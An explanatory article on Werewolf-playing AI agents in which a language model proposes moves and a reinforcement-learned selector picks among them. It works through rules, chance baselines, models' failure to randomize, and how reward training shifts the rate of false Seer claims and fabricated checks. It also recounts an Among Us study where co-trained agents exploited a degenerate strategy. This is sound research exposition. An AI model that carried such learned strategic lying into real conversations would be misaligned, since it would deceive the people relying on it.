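# Werewolf agents that pair language-model proposals with a reinforcement-learned action policy

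## The game of Werewolf and the two-part agent

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a party game in which a few players try to survive among a majority who do not know who they are. Dimitry Davidoff created it in 1986, according to *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026). Players accuse one another, defend themselves, claim roles and vote, and the minority can hardly win without misleading everyone else. Researchers have therefore had language models play it to test how well the models reason, persuade and deceive.

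In some Werewolf agents, a language model writes several things the player could say or do, and a separately trained program picks one. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such agent, the Strategic Language Agent (SLA). *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), which also retrains the language model. Both teams used the same seven-player version of the game.

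### The seven-player game

Two of the seven players are Werewolves, who know each other's roles. The other five form the village and know only their own roles. They are a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers.

Play starts at night. The Werewolf with the lower player number proposes someone to kill, and the other Werewolf decides. The Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks a player to protect, without knowing the Werewolves' target, and may pick themselves. If the Doctor and the Werewolves choose the same player, nobody dies.

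In the morning everyone hears who died, if anyone did. The dead leave at once and may not speak. Each survivor then makes one statement, in order of player number, so nobody can answer the last speaker before the vote. All survivors vote or abstain simultaneously, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. A random draw settles ties, and everyone sees who voted for whom. The village wins once both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number.

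This version of the game does not reveal the role of a player who leaves, though many others do. A village that votes out a self-declared Seer therefore does not learn whether that player was the real one. Players can sometimes deduce a role. In one game that Xu and colleagues logged in 2024, the village voted out a player whom the Seer, played by a human, had called a Werewolf. On the second day, the Seer pointed out that four players remained and the game was still running. Two living Werewolves among four players would have ended the game, so the player voted out the day before must have been a Werewolf.

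### What each side gains from talking

The Werewolves know who their teammates are and have to stop the other players from finding out. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved that in a game without a Seer, the Werewolves can do this by copying whatever the villagers agree to do, so the village can do no better than eliminate players at random. The Werewolves then have a reasonable chance of winning once they number about the square root of all players, or on the order of 100 in a game of 10,000. If there is a single Seer (a "detective" in the paper), they need to be a fixed fraction of all players.

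The village thus relies mainly on true information, and an ordinary Villager usually loses nothing by being honest. The Seer, however, can have good reason to keep quiet even when nobody lies about being the Seer. In *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, Wang (2024) studied rules close to these, in which players each make one statement in turn and a dead player's role is not announced. Wang first imposed an "honesty rule" that bars anyone from impersonating the Seer. Everyone then believes a Seer who speaks up, and the Werewolves kill that Seer the following night. Speaking early therefore means giving up later checks, but a Seer who waits may die before sharing the results.

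Without the honesty rule, a Werewolf can answer a true report with a false one. How well that works depends on the rules. In Brand's game, which has one detective and one mafioso, a mafioso who poses as the detective is certain to lose when there are five or more players, because the villagers can vote out both claimants in turn. Braverman and colleagues have the detective ask to be eliminated, so that the announced role proves the detective's messages genuine. Neither remedy works in the seven-player game, where a player's death does not prove their role and one wrong vote can lose the game. If six players remain on the first day and the village votes out the real Seer instead of the false one, the Werewolves need only one more kill to reach two against two, and only a lucky guess by the Doctor can stop them that night.

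### Lies, role claims and concealment

*Lying and Deception*, a philosophy article, gives the standard definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers dispute that intent to deceive is required, but this matters little in Werewolf, where a player who misstates their own role nearly always means to mislead. It is harder to determine what a language model believes, but the agent's private record of its role, teammate and night results can stand in for its beliefs. A statement that contradicts this record counts as a lie.

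Two kinds of lie recur in these games. A *false role claim* is a claim to a role that the speaker does not hold. In one of the 2024 games, a Werewolf began a sentence with "As a Villager, I agree with player_2". A *fabricated check* is an invented report of what the Seer learned at night. Xu and colleagues give an example in the 2025 paper that combines both lies. When the real Seer pressed for a vote against a Werewolf, the Werewolf claimed to be the real Seer and to have seen that the accuser was the Werewolf.

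*Concealment* means withholding one's role or knowledge without stating a falsehood. One SLA agent, playing the Seer, had checked a player who then died in the night. It told the others to watch for anyone "too eager to accuse" but did not mention its role or the check. This is not a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a person cannot lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement.

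Benchmarks often define deception more broadly. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) sorts Werewolf statements into omission, distortion, misdirection and fabrication, and treats all four as deception. The taxonomy in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also includes omission alongside fabrication and misleading framing. By that standard, the quiet Seer is also deceptive. These broader categories suit a study of misleading behaviour in general, but if a count includes them all, we can't tell whether an agent states more falsehoods or merely says less.

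A player's role also does not settle whether a statement is a lie. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 utterances from 150 Chinese-language games and caution that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. In one of the games from 2024, an AI agent playing the Doctor believed a Werewolf's claim to be the Seer and mistakenly assured the other players that it was true.

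### What chance alone would give

Win rates in this game are hard to read without a baseline, because the two sides do not start level. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, supplies a simple one. The model has no Seer or Doctor, the daily vote removes a player at random, and the Werewolves kill one of the others each night. Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the village's chance of winning at the start of a day with *n* players, *m* of them Werewolves. Each day and night together remove two players, and the vote hits a Werewolf with probability *m*/*n*, so

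*v*(*n*, *m*) = (*m*/*n*) · *v*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1) + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) · *v*(*n* − 2, *m*),

with *v* = 1 when no Werewolves are left and *v* = 0 when they are at least as many as the rest.

The seven-player game opens with a kill, so the first day begins with six players and two Werewolves. A random vote hits a Werewolf with probability 2/6, or 1/3. If it misses, five players remain, the Werewolves kill one, and two against two ends the game. If it hits, five players remain with one Werewolf among them, and the next kill leaves four. The second vote now has to find the last Werewolf, with probability 1/4, since another miss and another kill would leave one against one. The village must be right twice running:

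1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

The Doctor can improve the village's chances even without any discussion. If the Doctor saves someone on the first night, seven players take part in the first vote, and the same recurrence gives the village an 8/35 chance of winning, about 23 per cent. If the Werewolves choose at random among their five possible victims and the Doctor guards themselves, such a save happens one time in five. Counting only that first night, the village's chance rises from 8 per cent to about 11.

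The figure also depends heavily on the ending rule. In Migdał's main version, the game continues when the two sides are equal in number, and with six players, two of them Werewolves, the village's chance of winning is then 3/8 instead of 1/12. One sample game in the 2025 paper does continue at two against two, contrary to the paper's written rule, but we cannot tell from one log whether the measured games did the same. For the 2024 games, Xu and colleagues made several kinds of agent play the village side without speaking in the discussion. These silent villages won between 4 and 6 per cent of their games, much closer to 1/12 (about 8 per cent) than to 3/8 (about 38 per cent), which suggests that those games ended at equal numbers. The rate is plausibly a little below 1/12 because two Werewolves can vote together while silent villagers cannot coordinate.

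The trained agents reach village win rates of around 0.3, more than three times what blind voting would give.

### Policies, rewards and equilibria

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action available to a player in each situation. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by having the program play, giving it a numerical *reward*, and shifting probability towards actions that tended to bring more reward. In the SLA's training, every winner receives +100 and every loser −100, with small additional amounts for events such as a successful kill or a vote against a Werewolf. The LSPO version uses 300 instead of 100. Neither scheme directly rewards or penalises truth or falsehood. Training can therefore favour a lie only if it tends to lead to more reward, which depends largely on the opponents in training. In *self-play*, these opponents are current or earlier copies of the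 agent.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each side, such that no side can do better by changing only its own. Werewolf rewards whole teams, so Brand treats it as a two-player game, with each team as one player. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. *Exploitability* measures how much an opponent who knows a player's habits can gain from them. If someone plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays Paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the opponent gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. The opponent would gain nothing on average against a player at equilibrium.

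Lying works the same way. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer in every game is easily caught by players who know the habit, but one who never makes the claim leaves every real Seer unchallenged. Good play usually means making the claim in some games and not in others. Prompted language models are poor at varying their choices this way, which is the main reason for adding a trained policy.

### One turn through a two-part agent

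A *prompted agent* is a language model that plays from instructions alone. It reads the history of the game and writes one statement. In the two-part agent, a language model called the *proposer* writes possible statements, votes and night actions, called *candidates*, usually three per turn. A separately trained policy, the *selector*, picks among them.

Xu and colleagues print the three candidates from one such turn, in which the agent is player_4, a Werewolf, and the discussion is under way. The proposer has the agent's private record and everything the others have said. From these it has already drawn up a guess about each player's role, and it takes player_1 to be the likely Seer. It then writes its candidates one at a time, under an instruction to make each new one strategically different from those before it:

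- In the first, the agent says that it is the Seer, that it saw player_1 to be the Werewolf last night, and that the others should vote player_1 out. This is a false role claim with a fabricated check, aimed at the player who probably is the Seer.
- In the second, it suggests that player_2 or player_3 might be the Werewolf. The agent knows better, so the suggestion misleads, but it claims no role and hedges enough that calling it a lie is debatable.
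- In the third, it says that it would rather observe for now and hear from everyone else. That is concealment.

The selector receives the situation and the three candidates in numerical form, gives each candidate a probability, and draws one. The other players hear only the chosen statement, not the two rejected candidates or the private reasoning behind all three. The statement then joins the public history, and the next player speaks.

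Suppose the selector gives the first candidate, a lie, a probability of 0.7. A random choice among the three candidates would pick it one time in three, so the agent now tells this lie about twice as often, even though the proposer has written the same statements. If the proposer had offered no lie on this turn, training the selector could not have produced one. The effects of the proposer and the selector are harder to separate over a whole game, because the proposer reads the first day's false claim on the second day and may write more lies as a result. They are also harder to separate in LSPO, which trains the proposer as well. A higher win rate doesn't show whether the selector makes the agent lie more or only choose better among the lies the proposer already offers, because the agent can also win more by voting better or choosing better victims at night.

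## Why models choose badly and how candidate moves are generated

A language model can work out the right strategy for a game and then fail to follow it. In 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors, Xu and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose an action. GPT-4 reasoned correctly that it should pick each option a third of the time, but it picked Rock in 67 per cent of the games. An opponent who always played Paper would win 67 per cent of the games and lose at most 33 per cent, gaining an average of at least a third of a point per game.

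*Intrinsic bias* is a model's tendency to favour some actions even when it has reasoned that it should mix them. Xu and colleagues think models learn it from their training data. It matters in Werewolf because players watch one another for patterns. If the Werewolves always defend an accused teammate and copy that teammate's votes, a village that catches one of them can easily find the other.

### The cost of a predictable kill

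In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues describe an endgame in which only one Werewolf, the Seer and the Doctor are left, and all three know each other's roles. If the Werewolf kills one of the other two that night, it wins because only one player is left against it. If the Doctor guards the player the Werewolf targets, all three survive, and the Seer and Doctor can vote the Werewolf out in the morning.

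Both victims are equally good for the Werewolf, so the outcome depends only on whether the Doctor guesses the target. Suppose the Werewolf attacks the Doctor with probability *q* and the Seer otherwise. A Doctor who always guards themselves wins with probability *q*, and one who always guards the Seer wins with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is 1/2, no Doctor can win more than half the time.

Xu and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind most of their agents, this choice ten times. It attacked the Doctor nine times and the Seer once. At that rate, a Doctor who always guarded themselves would win 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. Ten trials are few, but ten flips of a fair coin give nine or more of the same side only about 2 per cent of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, though the true rate of attacking the Doctor could be well below 90 per cent.

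### Three choices in the seven-player game

Xu and colleagues also compared a prompted agent with the SLA in three situations from the full game.

| Situation | Best choice, according to Xu and colleagues | Prompted agent | SLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf picks a victim on the first night | Any player, with equal probability | Favours player_0 and player_1 over player_4, player_5 and player_6 | Roughly equal probabilities |
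| Doctor picks someone to guard on the first night | Themselves | Guards themselves with probability 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Villager votes after two players have claimed to be the Seer | Vote out the false Seer | Abstains with probability 0.69 | Abstains much less often |

Of the three situations, only the kill calls for a randomized choice. A Doctor who noticed that the prompted Werewolf favors player_0 and player_1 could guard one of them and block more kills. The other two situations each have a best action, which the prompted agent often fails to take. That is a different fault, although Xu and colleagues treat all three as intrinsic bias.

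The Doctor's mistake is common but has little effect on the chance of a save. If the Werewolves choose their victim at random, self-guarding works one time in five. Any other player has a one-in-three chance of being a Werewolf, and so of being in no danger, which lowers the chance of a save to 2/3 × 1/5, or about 13 per cent. Raising the rate of self-guarding from 0.62 to 0.94 therefore raises the chance of a first-night save only from about 17.5 to 19.6 per cent.

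Abstaining can do much more harm. Suppose six players remain on the first day, both Werewolves vote against the real Seer, and the real Seer votes against the false one. The other three players decide the outcome. If each abstains with probability 0.69, independently of the others, all three abstain about a third of the time, and the village loses its Seer by two votes to one. When the SLA votes in this situation, it is more likely to vote against the Werewolf than the Seer.

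These differences may not come from the selector alone, because the prompted agent in the first version of the paper also lacks the SLA's role deduction and list of candidates, and either could change what the agent does. Newer prompted models may not need a selector for the Doctor's choice. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester who wants the village's suspicion, prompted Doctors guard themselves almost every time. Guarding themselves is sound on the first night but not for the whole game. In one game, an SLA Doctor guarded a player who had claimed to be the Seer. The Seer lived to give more information, and the village won.

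### Whether newer models randomise better

Language models that can state the equilibrium strategy for a game mostly fail to play it. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) gave the same rock-paper-scissors prompt to 20 models, 100 times each. Every model stated the equilibrium correctly. To measure how far the choices strayed from it, the researchers added up the differences between each option's share and one third, then halved the total. A perfectly even split scores 0, and always making the same choice scores 0.667. GPT-4 chose Rock 67 per cent of the time, which works out at about 0.34. Eight of the 20 models did worse, including Qwen-2.5-Max, which made the same choice every time. GPT-4-turbo came closest to even play at 0.107, not far above the 0.06 or so that a perfect randomiser would average over 100 games by chance.

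Models are even worse at following uneven probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45 per cent and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. All eight models they tested behaved similarly, switching from almost never answering "1" to almost always doing so as the requested probability passed 50 per cent. A model like this could conclude that a Werewolf should claim to be the Seer in 40 per cent of games and then never make the claim.

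The latest evidence comes from matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The last Werewolf and the Doctor are in effect playing this game. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version that raised the matching player's prize for one of the two matches. At equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, because only the opponent's odds of choosing each option change. When the prize was largest, models that reasoned before answering chose the option with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies.

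The models' reasoning often contained the right answer. In at least 48 of the 68 replies Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium mix but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

An even split can also result from a fixed habit. When the prizes made both options equally good, all six models playing the matching side chose whichever option came first in the prompt at least 96 per cent of the time. Their choices split evenly only because Foster kept swapping the order. The same habit may explain the prompted Werewolf's first-night kills, since the game lists players by number, starting with player_0 and player_1. Shuffling the names would test this.

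Much of the bias seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training data alone does not explain it. Guo and colleagues found that most models preferred Rock, even though "paper" is more common than "rock" in large text collections. When they replaced the three words with random strings of letters, the choices stayed uneven and changed with the order of the options. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their *base* versions, which have only learned to predict text. Asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66 per cent of its probability on one digit, while its base version gave no digit more than 14 per cent.

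Gu and colleagues also measured how much an opponent could gain from a model's uneven choices. They told models to guard one of four servers, each with equal probability, against an attacker who learns their habits. If a model guarded all four equally often, the attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Against three recent Gemini models, an attacker who always chose the least guarded server would succeed 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

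These tests repeat the same prompt many times, but conversations in Werewolf differ from game to game. Even a model that always gave the same reply to the same history would therefore give somewhat varied replies across games. The tests best match the first night, when nobody has spoken yet.

Supplying models with random numbers is a simple remedy for part of the problem. Gu and colleagues found that capable models can turn a supplied random number into the right choice. When Foster offered a random-number tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to equilibrium play, and an opponent could no longer measurably exploit their habits. However, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 per cent of its decisions when the prizes were unequal, and its play hardly improved.

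In the SLA, the random choice among candidate moves happens outside the language model. Choosing evenly among them would need no training and, as Xu and colleagues point out, would already make the agent less predictable. But training is needed because the best probabilities are usually uneven and depend on the state of the game.

### From the game record to a guess at each role

Before writing any candidates, the agent breaks the game so far into short items and sorts them into three groups. *Facts* are the agent's own role and night actions, the announcements and the votes. The agent divides other players' statements into *potential truths* and *potential deceptions*, depending on how much it trusts the speaker.

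That trust comes from a guess at each player's role. The language model names the most likely role, explains why, cites the items that support the guess and rates its confidence from 5 (a pure guess) to 10 (certain). The program converts the confidence, *c*, into a reliability score, *r*:

*r* = 11 − *c* if the guess is Werewolf, and *r* = *c* otherwise.

The agent treats statements from players with reliability above 6 as potential truths and all other statements as potential deceptions. Suppose the agent is a Villager and believes with confidence 8 that player_3 is a Werewolf. Player_3's reliability is then 11 − 8 = 3, so the agent treats player_3's statements as potential deceptions. If the agent later decides with the same confidence that player_3 is the Seer, the reliability becomes 8 and the same statements become potential truths. A suspected Werewolf can never pass the threshold,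 because even a pure guess, which has confidence 5, gives a reliability of 11 − 5 = 6.

The rule is biased towards distrust. If the agent thinks a player is probably an ordinary Villager but has a confidence of only 5 or 6, the agent still treats that player's statements as potential deceptions.

Each time new information arrives, the agent sorts it using its previous guesses, guesses the roles again and re-sorts the record. It also deletes statements that no guess cites as evidence. This keeps the record short, and human players won somewhat more often against a stripped-down agent without this step. This process can also make early mistakes hard to undo, because the agent will treat a wrongly suspected player's defence as another potential deception. Misplaced trust also does damage. In the game where an AI Doctor believed a Werewolf's claim to be the Seer, the Doctor guarded that Werewolf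 the next night, while the Werewolf killed a Villager.

Guessing which of the other players is the Seer and which is the Doctor helps an agent playing as a Werewolf decide whom to kill and whom to accuse.

### Writing three candidates

The proposer works from the sorted record and the role guesses. For votes and night actions, the model generates all the candidates from a single prompt, which includes the instruction to "propose N diverse actions that correspond to different strategies". For statements, the model writes one candidate at a time, each meant to differ from those before it, as in the sample turn. This takes more calls to the model, but Xu and colleagues found that it produces better and more varied statements. They used the single-prompt method for votes and night actions because those are simpler. The model also writes private reasoning for every candidate, which the selector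 receives along with the action.

The prompt for statements tells the model to reason about the situation "only to yourself" and then speak to the others. It neither requests nor forbids lying, so any lie among the candidates comes from how the model interprets its role, perhaps encouraged by the requirement that candidates differ. Xu and colleagues observed that prompted models tend to play cautiously, with Werewolves trying to go unnoticed and Seers hesitating to share what they know. After a cautious statement, a Werewolf's next candidate may well be a bolder lie, because it has to be different. Asking for several candidates could therefore increase the number of lies to choose from before any selector is trained.

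To decide how many candidates to request, Xu and colleagues measured how much each extra one adds. They converted the candidates into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If *A* is the set of candidates already written and *a* is a new one, the added diversity is

div(*A*, *a*) = min ‖*e*(*a*) − *e*(*a′*)‖, taken over every *a′* in *A*,

where *e*(*a*) is the embedding of *a*. In words, this is the distance from the new candidate to the most similar existing one. If a third candidate is 0.5 away from the first and 0.1 away from the second, it scores 0.1, because it nearly repeats the second. An average of the two distances would partly hide the repetition.

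| Number of candidates (*N*) | Diversity added by the last one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.16 |

The third candidate adds about as much as the second, and the fourth adds clearly less, so Xu and colleagues settled on three. Sometimes a fourth candidate can only repeat an earlier one. For example, if five players are alive on the second night and two are Werewolves, the Werewolves have only three possible victims.

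The measure only roughly captures how much candidates differ in strategy. "I am the Seer, and player_1 is a Werewolf" and "I am the Seer, and player_1 is not a Werewolf" share nearly all their words and might have similar embeddings, but they push the vote in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are reasonable and suggest human judgement as a good way to decide whether candidates really differ. The measure also does not show whether any candidate is a lie.

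### A false claim, a diversion and a quiet statement

The three candidates in the sample turn described earlier differ in strategy. The proposer wrote the lie first, so in this case it did not need the demand for variety to produce one.

In that lie, player_4 poses as the Seer and accuses player_1, who is probably the real Seer. This is attractive because player_1 speaks before player_4 and cannot reply before the vote. If player_1 is the Seer, the village may vote out its best source of information. If the real Seer is instead player_5 or player_6, that player can contradict the claim immediately, and player_4 becomes one of two players claiming to be the Seer.

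The diversion towards player_2 or player_3 is safer because player_4 can back away from it later, but it does nothing to discredit player_1. The quiet statement commits player_4 to even less and allows almost any story the next day, but it lets the other players steer the discussion.

The selector can lie only when at least one of the proposer's three candidates is a lie, and it must lie when all three are. Suppose the proposer offers at least one lie on 60 per cent of a fixed set of turns, and three lies on 10 per cent. Depending on the selector, the agent could lie on anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent of those turns.

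The same limit applies to the night actions. An SLA Doctor can guard themselves with probability 0.94 only if the proposer includes that option at least 94 per cent of the time. The selector spreads first-night kills evenly, which it can do across five possible victims only if the proposer includes each of them in at least a fifth of games. LSPO can change this limit because it retrains the language model. Xu and colleagues found that the Werewolf's statements fell into three main clusters in the first round of that training and covered more strategies in later rounds.

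## Training the policy that picks among candidates

The selector has to choose among sentences that are new to it, which an ordinary policy network cannot do. Such a network has one output for each possible action and learns how much reward each output tends to bring. That works for rock-paper-scissors, where the second output always means Paper. In Werewolf, the second candidate may be a false Seer claim on one turn and a vague remark on the next, so a learned preference for the second candidate would be useless.

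Text adventure games pose the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares two network designs on *Saving John*, a game that offers at most four choices at a time. The first takes the text of the situation and all the choices together, and has one output for each position in the list of choices. Its average final reward was 9.0 at best. The second turns the situation and each choice into separate embeddings and scores a choice by how well the two match. This design reached 18.7, and it also coped with paraphrased choices it had not seen in training.

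### From text to a probability

The SLA's selector works similarly. Its description of the situation combines the sorted game record with the guesses about each player's role. Xu and colleagues use an OpenAI embedding model to turn this text into one embedding and to turn each candidate, together with its private reasoning, into another. A small network produces another embedding from a vector of facts about the player, such as number and role.

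The private reasoning and the role help the selector distinguish lies from true reports. The real Seer and a Werewolf can both write "I am the Seer, and player_1 is a Werewolf", but the reasoning behind the statement differs. The selector can learn to treat the two cases differently without true-or-false labels.

All the embeddings then pass through *self-attention*, an operation that adjusts each embedding based on the others. The score of a false claim can therefore depend on the other candidates. Xu and colleagues leave out the position markers that language models use to track word order, so shuffling the candidates does not change the probability of any of them. The prompted models in Foster's matching-pennies tests, by contrast, often chose whichever option came first.

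The network finally pools its output into a single state embedding, *s*, and compares it with the output embedding *a*ᵢ of each candidate:

scoreᵢ = (*s* · *a*ᵢ) / √*d*

*p*ᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The dot product *s* · *a*ᵢ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of each list, stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The second line turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

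In the sample turn, player_4 is a Werewolf with three candidates. If the false Seer claim scores 1.2, the diversion towards other players 0.4 and the quiet statement −0.3, the exponentials of these scores are about 3.32, 1.49 and 0.74, which add up to 5.55. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all three would not change them. The claim scores 0.8 higher than the diversion, which makes it about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen. Because the selector samples from these probabilities, the agent still makes the quiet statement about one time in eight.

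### What the reward pays for

The reward for winning dwarfs everything else, but several smaller *shaping rewards* arrive during the game. Xu and colleagues added them to speed up training. The first version of their paper gives these amounts:

| Event | Each Werewolf | Village side |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends | +100 for a win, −100 for a loss | +100 for a win, −100 for a loss |
| The Werewolves kill someone | +5 | −5 each |
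| The Seer's check finds a Werewolf | −2 | +2, Seer only |
| The Doctor saves the target | −5 | +5, Doctor only |
| A village player votes for a Werewolf | −1 | +1, voter only |
| A village player votes for a non-Werewolf | +1 | −1, voter only |
| The vote removes a Werewolf | −5 | +5 each |
| The vote removes a non-Werewolf | +5 | −5 each |

The later version lists the village's reward for voting out a Werewolf as −5 instead of +5. Training with that value would punish the village for every elimination, right or wrong, and teach it to abstain. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the trained Villagers abstain less than prompted ones when two players claim to be the Seer.

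None of the rewards in the table depend on what players say, so a lie by either side affects reward only through later events. If a Villager poses as the Seer and draws the next kill away from the real one, the lie leads to a reward of −5 for the kill, and the Seer's survival may also change the village's chance of winning.

### Imitation, then reinforcement

The selector first learns to imitate the choices of prompted agents. This gives it sensible play to build on, but it also inherits some of their habits, such as caution, and has to unlearn any that lose games. Other projects start similarly. The language model in *One Model, All Roles* (2026) first learned from Werewolf games played by human experts. Without this and other safeguards, its training easily collapsed into exploiting flaws in the reward.

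Reinforcement learning follows, for 10 million steps, with an algorithm called multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO). It extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a policy can move in response to any one batch of games. PPO needs two numbers for each choice the agent made:

- The *ratio*, *r*, is the candidate's probability under the policy being adjusted, divided by its probability when the agent chose it. It starts at 1.
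- The *advantage*, *A*, is how much better things went than expected. A second network, the *critic*, supplies the expectation.

PPO then adjusts the policy to raise the average of

min( *r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* ),

where "clip" holds *r* between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a choice that went well gains nothing more in this formula once its probability has risen by a fifth. A choice that went badly stops falling in the same way once it has lost a fifth. The purpose, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), is to learn quickly without becoming unstable. The next batch of games starts from the new probabilities, so large changes can still build up over many rounds.

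MAPPO objectives usually also reward *entropy*, meaning how spread out the policy's probabilities are, to discourage the policy from settling on one option too early. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) includes this reward in the version of MAPPO it applies to public-goods games.

MAPPO adds a better-informed critic to PPO. The agent needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information hidden from the player, which in Werewolf could include everyone's true role. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found that MAPPO matched or beat more elaborate methods in StarCraft, simulated football and the card game Hanabi. Three of them later worked on the SLA.

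"The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" tested MAPPO only in cooperative games, such as Hanabi, where all players share one reward. Werewolf pits two teams against each other, and even teammates earn different amounts, since only the Seer gains from a good check. MAPPO's success in Hanabi is therefore weak evidence that it will train well in Werewolf.

### One false claim, won and lost

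The sample turn shows how this changes the probability of a lie. Player_4 has just made the false Seer claim against player_1, which had a probability of 0.60. If Werewolves win about 70 per cent of games, then ignoring the small rewards, the critic's estimate should be roughly 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 points.

In the first game, player_1 really is the Seer. Two village players believe the claim and join both Werewolves in voting player_1 out. Each Werewolf gets 2 points for the vote and 5 for the elimination. The next kill adds 5 more and leaves two Werewolves against two village players, which wins the game and adds 100. The total is 112, which is 72 more than expected, so training raises the claim's probability from 0.60 towards 0.72 and lowers the combined probability of the diversion and the quiet statement from 0.40 towards 0.28.

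In the second game, player_4 faces the same record and candidates, but the Seer is player_5, who speaks next and contradicts the claim. All four village players vote against player_4, so each Werewolf loses 4 points for the votes and 5 for the elimination. That night the remaining Werewolf kills a Villager (+5), but the Seer's check finds that Werewolf (−2). The three surviving village players vote the Werewolf out (−3 and −5) and win (−100). If the eliminated player_4 shares in these later rewards, the total is −114, which is 154 less than expected. Training then lowers the claim's probability from 0.60 towards 0.48.

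The loss produces an update about twice as large as the win does, because the critic had predicted a win. At these values, the claim has to win about 68 per cent of its games to keep its probability from falling. A lie that won 60 per cent would become less likely, even though it won more often than it lost. Training therefore reinforces a lie only if it wins more often than the critic predicts, and the same standard applies to honest statements and to silence.

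Player_4 had no information that distinguished the two games, so the selector can only learn the claim's average result across situations that look alike. But it can use the player's number, which determines when the player speaks. If other players contradict early claims more than late ones, the selector can learn to choose the false claim only for players who speak near the end.

### Who else is at the table

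How often a false claim succeeds depends on who hears it. In each training game, four of the seven players use the current selector. The other three are earlier copies of it, known as *checkpoints*, or prompted agents with fixed styles. These prompted agents sort the record and guess roles as the SLA does, but they write only one action each and have no selector. Xu and colleagues wrote six styles for them:

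| Side | Style | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Quiet follower | Lie low and follow others' opinions |
| Werewolf | Active contributor | Pretend to be a Villager by joining in the search for Werewolves |
| Werewolf | Aggressive accuser | Accuse others to cause chaos and divert suspicion |
| Village | Secretive player | Hide your role to gather more information |
| Village | Proactive player | Reveal your role once you have crucial information |
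| Village | Default player | No extra instruction |

Two of the three Werewolf styles include an explicit instruction to mislead people in conversation. None includes an instruction to pose as the Seer, so if a fixed agent does this, the language model generated that tactic while following a broader instruction.

The village styles matter more for what the selector learns about its own lies. A proactive Seer with a result to report will contradict a false claim, while a secretive one may let it stand. Training only against secretive Seers would therefore make false claims look safer than they are. The choice of styles influences how much the trained agent lies, even though style is not part of the reward.

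Learning copies of the selector also often play with or against one another. When one is a Werewolf, three of the other six players are also learning copies. If roles are random, its teammate is a learning copy half the time, and so is the Seer.

Pure self-play would be simpler, but Xu and colleagues worry that it can cycle between strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Werewolves might learn to claim to be the Seer, and the village would then learn to ignore such claims. Once the Werewolves dropped the lie, the village would start trusting Seers again, and the lie would work once more. Playing against old checkpoints and players with fixed styles exposes the policy to earlier habits, so a strategy has to work against several kinds of player at once.

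Training with the mixed population had a small measured benefit. The agent won 0.70 of its games as the Werewolves and 0.30 as the village, compared with 0.66 and 0.26 after self-play alone (an earlier version of the paper has 0.24 for the village). Xu and colleagues played 100 games for each pairing in their first tournament. If each of these rates also came from 100 games, the standard error of the difference would be six or seven points, which is larger than the four-point gaps. Both gaps favour the mixed population, which is some evidence of a benefit, but chance could easily produce them.

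*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that copies of one policy can learn bad habits together. The researchers trained a language model to play a version of *Among Us*, a video game in which "crewmates" try to identify a hidden "imposter". When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped talking and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew the trick or a crewmate did not. Freezing one crewmate's policy solved the problem.

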